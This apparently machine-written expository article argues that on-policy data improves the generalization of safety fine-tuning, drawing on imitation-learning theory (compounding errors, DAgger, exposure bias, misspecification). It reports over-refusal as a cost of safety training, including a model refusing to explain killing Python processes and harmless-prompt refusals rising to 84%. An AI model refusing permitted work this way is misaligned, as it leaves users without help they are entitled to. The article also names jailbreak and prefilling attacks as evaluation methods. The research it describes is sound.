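# Why on-policy data matters for how well safety fine-tuning generalizes

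## Safety fine-tuning and the source of its training responses

Safety fine-tuning is a late stage of language model development in which developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, resist manipulation and report honestly. They start with a model that can already follow instructions, give it a set of prompts, and either show it good responses or score its own. The responses can come from people, a stronger model, or the model in training. Responses that the model produces as it trains are called on-policy data, and a growing body of research attributes better generalization to such data.

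### How the training methods work

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. To produce a response, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Researchers call $\pi_\theta$ a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. In a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. A complete response sampled from the policy is called a rollout.

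Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a fixed set of prompts with example responses and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make each token of those responses more probable, by minimizing $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over the set. This is a form of behavior cloning, which means learning to imitate an expert by predicting the expert's recorded actions. Because the model learns to copy whatever the set contains, every response in it has to be one the developers would want the model to give.

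In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a separate scorer rates them. The scorer may be a reward model fitted to human judgments or a guard model that classifies text as safe or harmful. Training then makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. *PolicyAlign* (2026) describes the main current approach to safety training as SFT on human-curated safe demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning to refine the result.

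Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a judge has marked as better. Direct preference optimization, the best-known version, makes the better response more likely relative to the other without a separate reward model. The responses can come from models other than the one being trained. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes two open models whose developers took every preferred response from one large outside model and every rejected response from a small one.

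Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model. In the older, offline form, the teacher writes a response and the student imitates it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at each position. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) favors this form for passing safe behavior from one model to another because the teacher can correct the student on partial responses that the student actually produces. When the teacher is a copy of the student with a more helpful prompt, the method is called on-policy self-distillation.

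### Degrees of on-policy data

On-policy data, in the strict sense, are responses sampled from the current version of the model in training, under the prompt it will receive in use. All other responses are off-policy, including those from an earlier version of the model and those the current model generated with an added instruction to refuse. *SDGO* (2025) applies the strict sense to safety. In each round, the latest version of the model answers a set of requests, both in plain form and reworded as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), so that the training data match the model's current weaknesses.

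The term is often used more loosely. In preference training, Lambert explains, people also call data on-policy when an earlier checkpoint of the same model generated it. Two papers that report on-policy training can therefore mean different things, so it is more useful to ask how on-policy a dataset is than whether it is on-policy. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared four degrees: responses from a separate 70-billion-parameter model, responses from the starting model, responses generated afresh at the start of each epoch (one full pass through the training prompts), and responses generated afresh at every training step.

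Take a request for step-by-step help in breaking into another person's email account, and a model that at present usually complies.

If the training response comes from outside the model, a person or a larger model writes a refusal, perhaps with some reasoning about privacy and the law. SFT then makes each token of that text more probable. The data doesn't include the model's habitual opening, "Sure", or anything the model would write after it.

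With fixed self-generated data, the model writes the refusals itself before training begins. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) puts an instruction before each harmful request: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." A frozen copy of the model responds, a guard model discards unsafe responses, and the developers remove the instruction. Each training example is then the plain request followed by a refusal in the model's own words. Without the instruction, a compliant model yields few refusals. For comparison, Lee and colleagues also sampled five responses per prompt with no instruction and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A request that the model handles safely one time in five would pass that filter with probability $0.2^5$, or about three times in ten thousand, so the resulting set consists mostly of requests that the model already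 refuses.

Text of this kind stays close to what the model would say unprompted. Its perplexity under the original model (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each position) was 1.55 for one 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1, a dataset of responses by a larger teacher model. The text is still off-policy because the helping instruction shaped it. It also "becomes increasingly off-policy during fine-tuning," as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because the set is fixed while the model changes with every update.

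Refreshing the data each epoch limits the second problem. After one pass through the prompts, the partly trained model answers the email request again, a judge removes harmful answers, and the model trains on the remaining refusals in the next pass. Chen and colleagues tried this on instruction following and general knowledge, where the judge checked for correct answers. Training only on the starting model's responses caused severe forgetting of other abilities, while refreshing the responses each epoch caused little or none. These were not safety tasks, but the result shows that two "self-generated" datasets can have quite different effects.

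At the most on-policy end, the model answers the request as a user would send it at every training step. Even if the model starts to comply, its response is used for training, though not as an example to imitate. In reinforcement learning, a guard model gives the whole response a low score, and the update makes that response less probable. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead use a frozen copy of the model to teach the student, which is the model being trained. At each token, the copy receives the request, a strict instruction to refuse, and the student's text so far. The student is trained to match the copy's probabilities for the next token. If the student begins with "Sure", it is corrected at that token and at each one after it.

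Sampling during training is slow, which is why intermediate degrees of on-policy training exist. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Lee and colleagues needed about 3 hours to generate a fixed set of the model's own responses and train on it. Reinforcement learning took 21.3 hours, and on-policy self-distillation took 37.2.

### Prompt, response and judge

The term "on-policy" concerns who wrote the response. It is easy to confuse this with who wrote the prompt or who judged the result. An attacker can write the prompt, and the response is on-policy as long as the current model gives it. An outside classifier can judge the response without making it off-policy. Four ways of training on the same prompts, those of a public dataset called SafeChain, show how the roles can vary:

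| Training method | Author of the response | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a teacher (SafeChain's own responses) | A larger model | Guard model, as a filter |
| Fixed self-generated data (ThinkSafe) | The starting model, with an instruction to refuse | Guard model, as a filter |
| Reinforcement learning | The current model | Guard model, as a score for the whole response |
| On-policy self-distillation | The current model | A copy of the starting model with an instruction to refuse, at each token |

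Replacing a teacher's responses with fixed self-generated ones changes the source of the responses but not the kind of feedback the student gets on them. Moving from fixed self-generated data to on-policy self-distillation changes both. The student trains on fresher responses, and it gets richer feedback because it matches a teacher's full set of probabilities instead of copying single tokens from a finished text. Fu and colleagues credit their gains over ThinkSafe to on-policy supervision, but their main comparison makes both changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

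The judge can also bias what a model learns. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, since that person may reward flattery. Fu and colleagues used the same automatic judge, the guard model Llama Guard, to filter ThinkSafe's training data and to count harmful responses in the tests, and they warn that their absolute figures may reflect its errors.

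### What it means for safety training to generalize

A model that has learned to refuse the email request might be tested on a request to break into a bank account. This tests generalization to new requests on the same topic, which is the easiest kind. Standard benchmarks of harmful requests mostly measure this or something close to it.

A harder test keeps the harmful aim of a request but changes the framing. Fu and colleagues trained on SafeChain prompts, then attacked their models in four ways: human-written jailbreak templates; persuasive rewordings; "prefilling", which forces the response to begin with compliant words; and an automated attacker that revises its prompt after each failure. A model that refuses every plain request in a benchmark may still comply under one of these attacks.

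Generalizing to new kinds of misbehavior is harder still. For example, researchers might test whether training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it less likely to flatter users or hide its own mistakes. The training data contain no examples of these behaviors, so any improvement has to come from something broader than a habit of refusing.

Generalization can also mean preserving other abilities, since the training is meant to change nothing outside its target. Chen and colleagues measure this using the gain, which is the rise in accuracy on the trained task, and the drop, which is the average fall in accuracy on other tasks. They count resistance to harmful requests among those other abilities, because training on an unrelated task can weaken it.

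### Measuring safety and its costs

Attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that obtain a harmful response. A low average can hide widespread vulnerability. Only 1.4% of attempts with human-written jailbreaks succeeded against one 8-billion-parameter model that Fu and colleagues trained on fixed self-generated refusals. Yet for 90.6% of the harmful behaviors in the test, at least one of the many jailbreak templates succeeded, and an attacker needs only one. *Can Native Safety Travel?* uses attack success rate to test durability, recording how far it rises after further fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics.

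A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on attack success, so evaluators also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Lambert reproduces a 2023 example in which Claude 2.1 declined to explain how to "kill" Python processes, a routine way to stop programs. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that too many safety examples in a fine-tuning set led models to reject harmless queries. When Lee and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on immediate refusals with no real reasoning, harmful responses on one benchmark fell from 66% to 12%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 5% to 84%.

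The other drawback is the safety tax, which is what *Safety Tax* (2025) called the loss of reasoning ability in models that regain safety after reasoning training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as the drop from reasoning performance before safety training, $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)$, to performance after it, $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)$, or zero if performance holds steady or improves. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) extends the term to general performance and treats it as another name for the older "alignment tax". It also calls the loss inevitable, which is too strong. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, training on SafeChain's teacher-written responses lowered a 0.6-billion-parameter model's average reasoning accuracy by about 5 points, but an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family gained 2.6 points.

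*One-Token Rollout* (2025) proposes that on-policy data are a critical reason why reinforcement learning generalizes better than SFT in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. The corresponding thesis for safety is that, when the prompts and the judge are the same, fine-tuning on the current model's own responses generalizes better to new requests, framings and kinds of misbehavior than fine-tuning on responses from any other source. Under this thesis, it also causes less over-refusal and less loss of ability, and both advantages arise largely because the model learns to correct its own mistakes before they compound.

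## Compounding errors when a model imitates an expert

The idea that mistakes compound comes from imitation learning, the study of how a machine can learn a task, such as driving or playing a video game, from recordings of an expert. A learner that has seen only an expert's good performance has no example to follow after its first mistake, so one mistake can lead to many.

### States, actions and costs

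The learner makes a sequence of $T$ decisions, where $T$ is called the horizon. At each step it observes a state $s$, such as the image on a screen, and picks an action $a$, such as a steering angle. The action influences the next state. The learner's policy is $\hat\pi$ and the expert's is $\pi^*$. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps. In the simplest case, a step costs 1 if the learner's action differs from the expert's and 0 if it matches.

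Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate after behavior cloning, averaged over the states in the expert's runs. If the learner met only such states when deployed, it would make about $T\varepsilon$ mistakes in a run of $T$ steps. But its own actions determine which states it meets, and a mistake can take it to a state the expert never reached, where $\varepsilon$ does not measure its behavior.

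### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The proof below follows lecture slides by Sokolov (2018), *Behavioral Cloning*. It assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the learner's error rate on the states the expert visits at step $t$, so the average of the $\varepsilon_t$ is $\varepsilon$.

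1. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would do, so it is still in a state from the expert's runs. The probability that its first mistake comes at step $i$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_i$.
2. The probability of a mistake somewhere before step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_{t-1}$. In that case, assume the worst, which is a cost of 1 at step $t$.
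3. If the learner has made no earlier mistake, it can add to the expert's cost only by making one now. This adds at most $\varepsilon_t$.
4. The expected extra cost at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$. Over the whole run, an error at step $i$ counts once for every step from $i$ to the end:

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{T}(T-i+1)\,\varepsilon_i \;\le\; T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\varepsilon_i \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

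Early errors do the most damage, and the expected total reaches $T^2\varepsilon$ only if all of the error on the expert's states falls on the first step. This happens in a small example with three states. From the start state, the right action leads to a good state, where the expert remains, and the wrong action leads to a bad state. Suppose the learner takes the wrong action at the start with probability $\varepsilon T$, always acts correctly in the good state and always acts wrongly in the bad one. The expert never enters the bad state, so the learner's errors there can't be detected from the expert's recordings. On the expert's states, the learner has an error rate of $\varepsilon T$ on one step out of $T$, which averages to $\varepsilon$. When the learner acts on its own, it is wrong at all $T$ steps with probability $\varepsilon T$, so its expected number of errors is $\varepsilon T^2$.

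The example proves that no better bound follows from $\varepsilon$ alone, but not that behavior cloning usually fails this badly. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that a learner copying a single expert run would take the right first action and solve this problem perfectly.

### A 200-step example

Let $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 200$, with the same risk of a first mistake at every step. Suppose that the learner never recovers: after one mistake, every later step is also wrong. If the first mistake comes at step $t$, the learner spends $T-t+1$ steps in error, so the expected number is

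$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \approx 18.8$$

A learner with the same error rate that recovers at once averages only $200 \times 0.001 = 0.2$ steps in error. The learner that doesn't recover averages 18.8, but it makes no mistakes in about 82% of runs and spends about 104 of the 200 steps in error in the other 18%. Doubling the horizon to 400 steps raises the average to 70.5 without recovery and 0.4 with it. The general bound for 200 steps is 40, about twice the 18.8 average, because it allows for all the error to fall at the start.

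Sokolov also gives an example closer to writing, in which the learner must output a sequence of identical labels. The learner copies the previous label but flips it with probability $\varepsilon$. During training the previous label is always correct, but in use it is the learner's own output, so one flip makes every later label wrong until another flip reverses it. With the same numbers, this learner makes about 17.7 errors.

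### DAgger: labels for the learner's own states

To learn how to recover, the learner needs examples that begin after a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to collect them, called Dataset Aggregation or DAgger:

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
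2. Run the current policy and save the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Have the expert label each state with the action it would take there.
4. Add these labeled states to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on the whole dataset and return to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation. The expert can also take control at randomly chosen steps, less often with each round. Early policies are poor, and without the expert's control they may fill the dataset with states that a better policy would never reach.

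DAgger collects states on-policy, but the expert supplies the action labels. Its dataset also keeps states visited by earlier versions of the learner, which are, strictly speaking, off-policy.

### The guarantee and recoverability

DAgger's guarantee depends on how much harm one wrong action does if the expert then takes over. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call this the recoverability parameter, $\mu$. In terms of costs,

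$$\mu = \max_{s,a,t}\,\big[\,Q^*_t(s,a) - Q^*_t(s,\pi^*(s))\,\big]$$

where $Q^*_t(s,a)$ is the expected cost from step $t$ onward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the expert after that.

Now let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate on its own states. Imagine that the learner controls the first $k$ steps of a run and the expert controls the rest. With $k=0$ the cost is $J(\pi^*)$, and with $k=T$ it is $J(\hat\pi)$. Raising $k$ by one gives the learner one more decision, in a state that it reached itself. This adds cost only if the learner makes a mistake there, and then at most $\mu$. Over $T$ such changes,

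$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \mu T\varepsilon$$

The remaining task is to find a policy with a low error rate on its own states. In each DAgger round, the current policy produces a batch of states, and the next policy trains on every batch so far. For suitable loss functions, the policies' average error on their own batches approaches $\varepsilon_N$ over many rounds, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the collected states. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so Ross and colleagues conclude that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $\mu T$, one of the policies has a $J$ of at most $J(\pi^*) + \mu T\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant.

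The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which simple linear models can have but neural networks generally do not. The guarantee is also weak if $\varepsilon_N$ is large, which happens when no available policy can match the expert in both ordinary states and states that follow a mistake.

With $\varepsilon_N = 0.001$ and 200 steps, the main term $\mu T\varepsilon_N$ is 0.2 if $\mu = 1$ and 2 if $\mu = 10$. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, $\mu$ is 200 and the term is 40, the same as the bound for behavior cloning. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, error can grow quadratically with the number of steps in the worst case, even if the learner can query the expert during its own runs. Foster and colleagues found conditions under which behavior cloning also achieves linear growth.

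DAgger treats mistakes the expert could repair the same as those it couldn't. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car goes over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to imitate. A learner trained only to minimize disagreements with the expert might therefore learn to drive off immediately. Their alternative, AggreVaTe, tries an action, lets the expert finish the run and trains the learner on the resulting cost.

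### Driving and Super Mario

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering for each image, and a linear model learned to predict it. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps from the expert, because those laps were nearly identical and contained few examples of recovery. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which switches at random among policies from different rounds, the car still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, the car almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15.

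In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner saw only features of the image. The score was the average distance Mario traveled in randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Each round added 5,000 data points. Behavior cloning again stopped improving. Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and so never showed how to get free. DAgger reached 2,980 when the learner had full control after the first round, and 3,030 when the expert kept a share of control that halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's help freed Mario in early rounds, which made the data more varied.

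These results support the proposed mechanism well, since the failures occurred in the situations missing from the recordings, and more recordings didn't help. A third test, on handwriting, is closer to text generation and showed a smaller effect. The model read each word from left to right, using its guess for each letter to help read the next. Accuracy was 82% when it read each letter independently, 83.6% when it trained with the correct previous letter and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess changed only a small part of the next input, because the model still saw the image of the next letter.

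### Translating the argument to text

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) work out the correspondence between imitation learning and text generation. The last row of the table below extends it to DAgger.

| Term | Driving game | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The image on the screen | The prompt plus the tokens written so far |
| Action | A steering angle | The next token |
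| Change of state | The kart moves | The program appends the token to the text |
| Horizon | Steps in a run | Tokens in a response |
| Expert | A human driver | The author of the training responses |
| Behavior cloning | Predicting recorded steering | SFT |
| DAgger's labels | The driver's steering for images the learner reached | A teacher's next token for text the learner wrote |

Writers vary their words, so the assumption that the expert always acts the same way does not hold for text. Rajaraman and colleagues show that a quadratic bound still holds if $\varepsilon$ instead measures the distance between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities.

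In language modeling, the mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, attribute it to showing a model only real text during training, never its own predictions. When the model then generates text, an odd word can create an unfamiliar context and lead to further errors.

An early remedy was scheduled sampling. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, randomly replaced some of the correct previous words in the model's input with its own predictions, and did so more often as training went on. On image captions, this raised a standard measure of overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Using only the model's own words from the start lowered it to 11.2.

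Scheduled sampling changes the states without getting new labels from an expert. Ranzato and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the training target is still the fifth word of the original, so the model learns to write "walk" again. With DAgger, an expert would show how to continue from the words the model wrote. In 2015 there was generally no practical way to compute that continuation for text. Today a teacher model can supply it, as in on-policy distillation. *PolicyAlign* cites exposure bias as a reason for using that method in safety training.

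Measurements on language models show some compounding, though far less than the worst case. Arora and colleagues compared a small GPT-2 model's errors on its own text with those on human text, for passages of up to 512 tokens. Total error grew almost quadratically with length. Yet error was only 61% higher than it would have been without compounding when the model always chose the most likely token, and 25% higher with fairly random sampling. The theoretical maximum at such lengths is several hundred times the non-compounding level. An earlier study, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), found no noticeable difference in quality when a model continued its own text instead of human text.

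In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns and inserted errors into the record of earlier answers. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the total it already had, so an old error did not automatically make the next turn wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. This happened in larger models too, but not in models that reasoned at length before answering.

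*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) also applies DAgger to language model agents, which act over many turns and observe the results. A student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher worked together on fixing software bugs, with one of them chosen at random to act on each turn, and the teacher labeled every state. The teacher acted less often as training progressed. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of real bugs, the trained 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3% and the 8-billion-parameter student 29.8%, which were 3.9 and 3.6 points above on-policy distillation, the strongest alternative tested. Since on-policy distillation also trains on the student's own states, the margin is mainly evidence for letting the teacher take some of the turns early in training.

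### A response that has begun to comply

Suppose every training response to the earlier request for help breaking into someone's email account is a perfect refusal. The states in the data are then the request alone, the request followed by "I", the request followed by "I can't", and so on. None of them is the request followed by "Sure, here is how", because a perfect refusal never begins that way. SFT on these responses therefore doesn't directly train the model on what to write next if it does begin that way.

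This closely resembles the three-state example, with refusal as the good state and compliance as the bad one. Suppose that responses are $T = 200$ tokens long, and that the trained model opens with "Sure" 1% of the time but otherwise matches the refusals exactly. Its average error on the training states is only $\varepsilon = 0.01/200 = 0.00005$ per token. If it always complies after "Sure", it produces an average of $0.01 \times 200 = 2$ harmful tokens per response, which equals $T^2\varepsilon$.

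The low average is misleading because the errors fall on the tokens that matter most. Fu and colleagues cite earlier findings that a few tokens near the start often determine whether a response refuses or complies. Yet *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that standard SFT weights every token in a response equally, including filler.

A prefilling attack makes the problem worse because the forced opening puts the model in the bad state every time. The quadratic bound then doesn't apply, because it assumes that the learner starts in the same states as the expert.

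The model may still refuse. SFT changes parameters that the model uses in every context, so a habit of refusing may carry over to openings that were absent from the data. Recovery is also easy in principle, because a careful writer who has to continue from "Sure" can still write "I see why you're asking, but I can't help with that." One bad token therefore usually does little harm if the expert takes over, and $\mu$ is small. For an agent, $\mu$ can be much larger, because a single action may send an email or delete a file.

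On-policy training reaches these states whenever the model begins to comply, and a teacher or scorer can then correct what follows. But these examples become rarer as training succeeds. Once the model opens with "Sure" only 1% of the time, about one rollout in a hundred contains an example. DAgger would keep the examples from earlier rounds, but training only on fresh rollouts discards them. This is one reason to add harmful openings to the training data deliberately.

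## Whether the compounding-error argument holds for language models

Applied to safety training, the compounding-error argument has five premises:

1. After SFT, the model sometimes departs from its demonstrator, the person or model that wrote the training responses.
2. These departures lead to text that the demonstrations did not cover.
3. The model behaves worse on such text and has trouble recovering.
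4. On-policy data covers that text and teaches the model what to do there.
5. The benefit carries over to prompts outside the training set.

The conclusion that on-policy data generalizes better depends on all five. The first four concern what happens within a response, which is the usual subject of imitation learning theory. The fifth concerns what happens when the prompts change.

### How quickly departures become rare

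The quadratic bound takes the learner's error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead asked how many demonstrations behavior cloning needs, and concluded that the classical analysis is too pessimistic. Their result has three main conditions. Training must use the logarithmic loss, as SFT does. The learner must use the same parameters at every position in the sequence, as a transformer does. The learner must also be able to represent the expert's policy, a condition called realizability.

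Suppose the learner picks from a finite set of policies $\Pi$ after seeing $n$ demonstrations, and no response can cost more than $R$ in total. If the expert always acts the same way in a given state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length $T$ does not appear. If every token can incur a penalty of up to 1 (dense rewards), then $R = T$ and the extra penalty grows linearly with length instead of quadratically. If a judge gives one verdict per response, then $R = 1$ and length makes no difference.

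The proof works with whole responses instead of single tokens:

1. Because token probabilities multiply, minimizing the summed log loss selects the policy under which the demonstrated responses, taken whole, are most likely. A standard result on maximum likelihood then gives $D_H^2 \le 2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. Here $D_H^2 = \sum_y (\sqrt{\hat P(y)} - \sqrt{P^*(y)})^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the student's and the expert's distributions over responses. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have no response in common.
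2. Let $\rho$ be the probability that student and expert choose differently at least once in a response. For an expert with fixed choices, $\rho \le 4D_H^2$.
3. It makes no difference to $\rho$ which of them is writing, because the text is the same until their first disagreement.
4. A response without a disagreement costs what the expert's would, and any other costs at most $R$ more. The extra cost is therefore at most $R\rho \le 4R\,D_H^2$.

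The older proof starts from the average error per token, $\varepsilon$, so it has to allow for a departure in a fraction of responses as large as $T\varepsilon$. Maximum likelihood directly limits the fraction of responses that contain a departure. The new proof still assumes the worst possible outcome after a departure, so it doesn't depend on the model recovering.

In the earlier example of a model that opens with "Sure" 1% of the time and then always complies, $\rho = 0.01$. Doubling the response length to 400 tokens raises the average number of harmful tokens from 2 to 4, but the attack success rate, which is the share of responses that are harmful, stays at 1%.

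Foster and colleagues also proved that interaction with the expert cannot improve on the linear rate without further assumptions. They built a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which any imitation learner, online or offline, can have an expected extra cost of order $T/n$. This holds even though a single mistake costs at most 1 if the expert then takes over.

The quadratic lower bound from Rajaraman and colleagues is compatible with this. It applies to learners that use a separate rule for each step, so their set of possible policies grows with $T$. It also relies on the learner not knowing what state an untried action leads to, whereas a language model's next state is always the old text plus the new token.

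The guarantee is weaker for real safety training because the people who write demonstrations vary their wording. With such experts, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as $T^2$ under dense rewards, whether the learner is online or offline. When each response gets a single verdict, the error bound still doesn't depend on length, but it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it requires four times as many demonstrations.

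The bound is also far too loose to predict actual error rates. For an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter, $\log|\Pi|$ can be as large as about $9\times10^{10}$, which is far larger than the number of examples in any safety dataset. The result is still informative about how error grows with length.

### An experiment with brackets

Foster and colleagues' language experiment gives the theory mixed support. They trained a small transformer, the expert, to complete strings of three kinds of brackets by closing every open bracket in the right order. They then trained a student with the same architecture but fresh weights on the expert's completions. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the student failed more often as the completions grew longer.

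Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, since longer completions require a more complex policy. The norms of the expert's weight matrices, a rough measure of complexity, did grow with length. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out compounding errors, because no comparison student was trained on its own completions.

The theory fit the results better on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, where the difficulty didn't depend on length. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps, the gap between student and expert stayed about the same on the walking task and narrowed on the Atari game. A safety response with long reasoning is probably more like the bracket task, because later sentences depend on earlier ones.

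### When the student cannot copy the expert

Realizability is the condition most likely to fail. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied misspecification, where no setting of the student's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. A fair standard is then the best student available, and the approximation factor $C$ measures how far a training method falls short of it:

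$$D_H^2(\hat P, P^*) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(P^\pi, P^*) + \text{(a term that vanishes as } n \text{ grows)}$$

For next-token prediction with the log loss, they found that $C$ can be of order $T$. More demonstrations don't help, because the wrong student has the lower loss.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose responses are 200 tokens long and only two students are available:

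- Student A matches the expert on 99.9% of responses. On the other 0.1%, it gives each token a tenth of the expert's probability. Its average log loss exceeds the expert's by $0.001 \times 200 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.46$.
- Student B is slightly wrong at every token, with an excess log loss of 0.002 each time, or 0.40 in total.

B has the lower SFT loss, but its squared Hellinger distance from the expert is about 0.19, roughly 95 times A's distance of about 0.002. A's distance is smaller because A is nearly always right, whereas B is always slightly off.

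Rohatgi and colleagues proved a lower bound of order $T$ on the approximation factor that also covers some online methods. It applies to any learner that fixes its rule for each position in turn, based on the expert's rules so far and its own earlier ones, even if the learner has perfect access to the expert's probabilities. One example is the Forward algorithm, an online method that trains a separate policy for each step on states the learner itself has reached. Collecting data on-policy is therefore not enough to remove the amplification when the training objective is still a sum of per-token losses.

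This barrier is most meaningful when each position has separate parameters, but a transformer shares parameters across positions. In the construction behind the barrier, the best student's squared distance from the expert is $2^{-T}$, or about $6\times10^{-61}$ for 200 tokens, so even a 200-fold increase would be negligible in practice. However, the amplification for ordinary log loss also occurs at larger distances. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether other online methods can avoid the barrier.

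They also show that a constant approximation factor is possible using only the expert's demonstrations. The method, called a $\rho$-estimator, compares candidate policies by their probabilities for whole responses. It is impractical for large models, but it shows that the offline data contain enough information to avoid amplification, so the failure comes from the per-token objective.

The choice of distance also matters. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) describes a later result that ordinary next-token training has a constant approximation factor when error is measured by the KL divergence from expert to student. By that measure, B is the better student in the example above. For safety, Hellinger distance seems more relevant, because a test that counts harmful responses gives each response the same weight, however low a probability the student gave it.

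### Whether safety tuning is misspecified

Rohatgi and colleagues name distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as a likely case of misspecification. In safety tuning, this would apply to a small model that learns from a large model's reasoned refusals. The small model may be unable to reproduce the teacher's reasoning about computer misuse law but still able to refuse every request to break into an account. Misspecification in the wording is harmless unless the decision depends on the wording, as it can in reasoning models, where a garbled argument may lead to the wrong conclusion.

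The perplexity figures from Lee and colleagues measure how unfamiliar the teacher's text was to the student before training. They don't show whether the student could learn to produce that text, so they don't settle the question.

Misspecification can also arise when the demonstrator has information that the student lacks. In robotics, a human demonstrator may see things that the robot's sensors miss. In ThinkSafe, the demonstrator is given an instruction that labels the prompt harmful, but the student is not. This hardly matters for clearly harmful requests, but when a request is ambiguous, the student has to infer the label from the prompt alone, and no parameter setting can supply a fact missing from the prompt. On-policy self-distillation has the same problem.

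Misspecification is therefore most plausible when a small student learns from a large teacher and when requests are borderline. It is less plausible when a model learns from its own refusals of plainly harmful requests, and Foster and colleagues' argument against the need for on-policy data is strongest in that case.

### Unfamiliar text and recovery

A language model's departure from the demonstrations matters only if the resulting text is unfamiliar in a way that changes the model's behavior, as an opening of "Sure" might be after training only on refusals. Departures lead to uncovered text in a trivial sense, since changing a single token produces a new state. But a fresh response from the demonstrator would also be new text, and a student that writes "I cannot" where the demonstrations have "I can't" has no trouble continuing.

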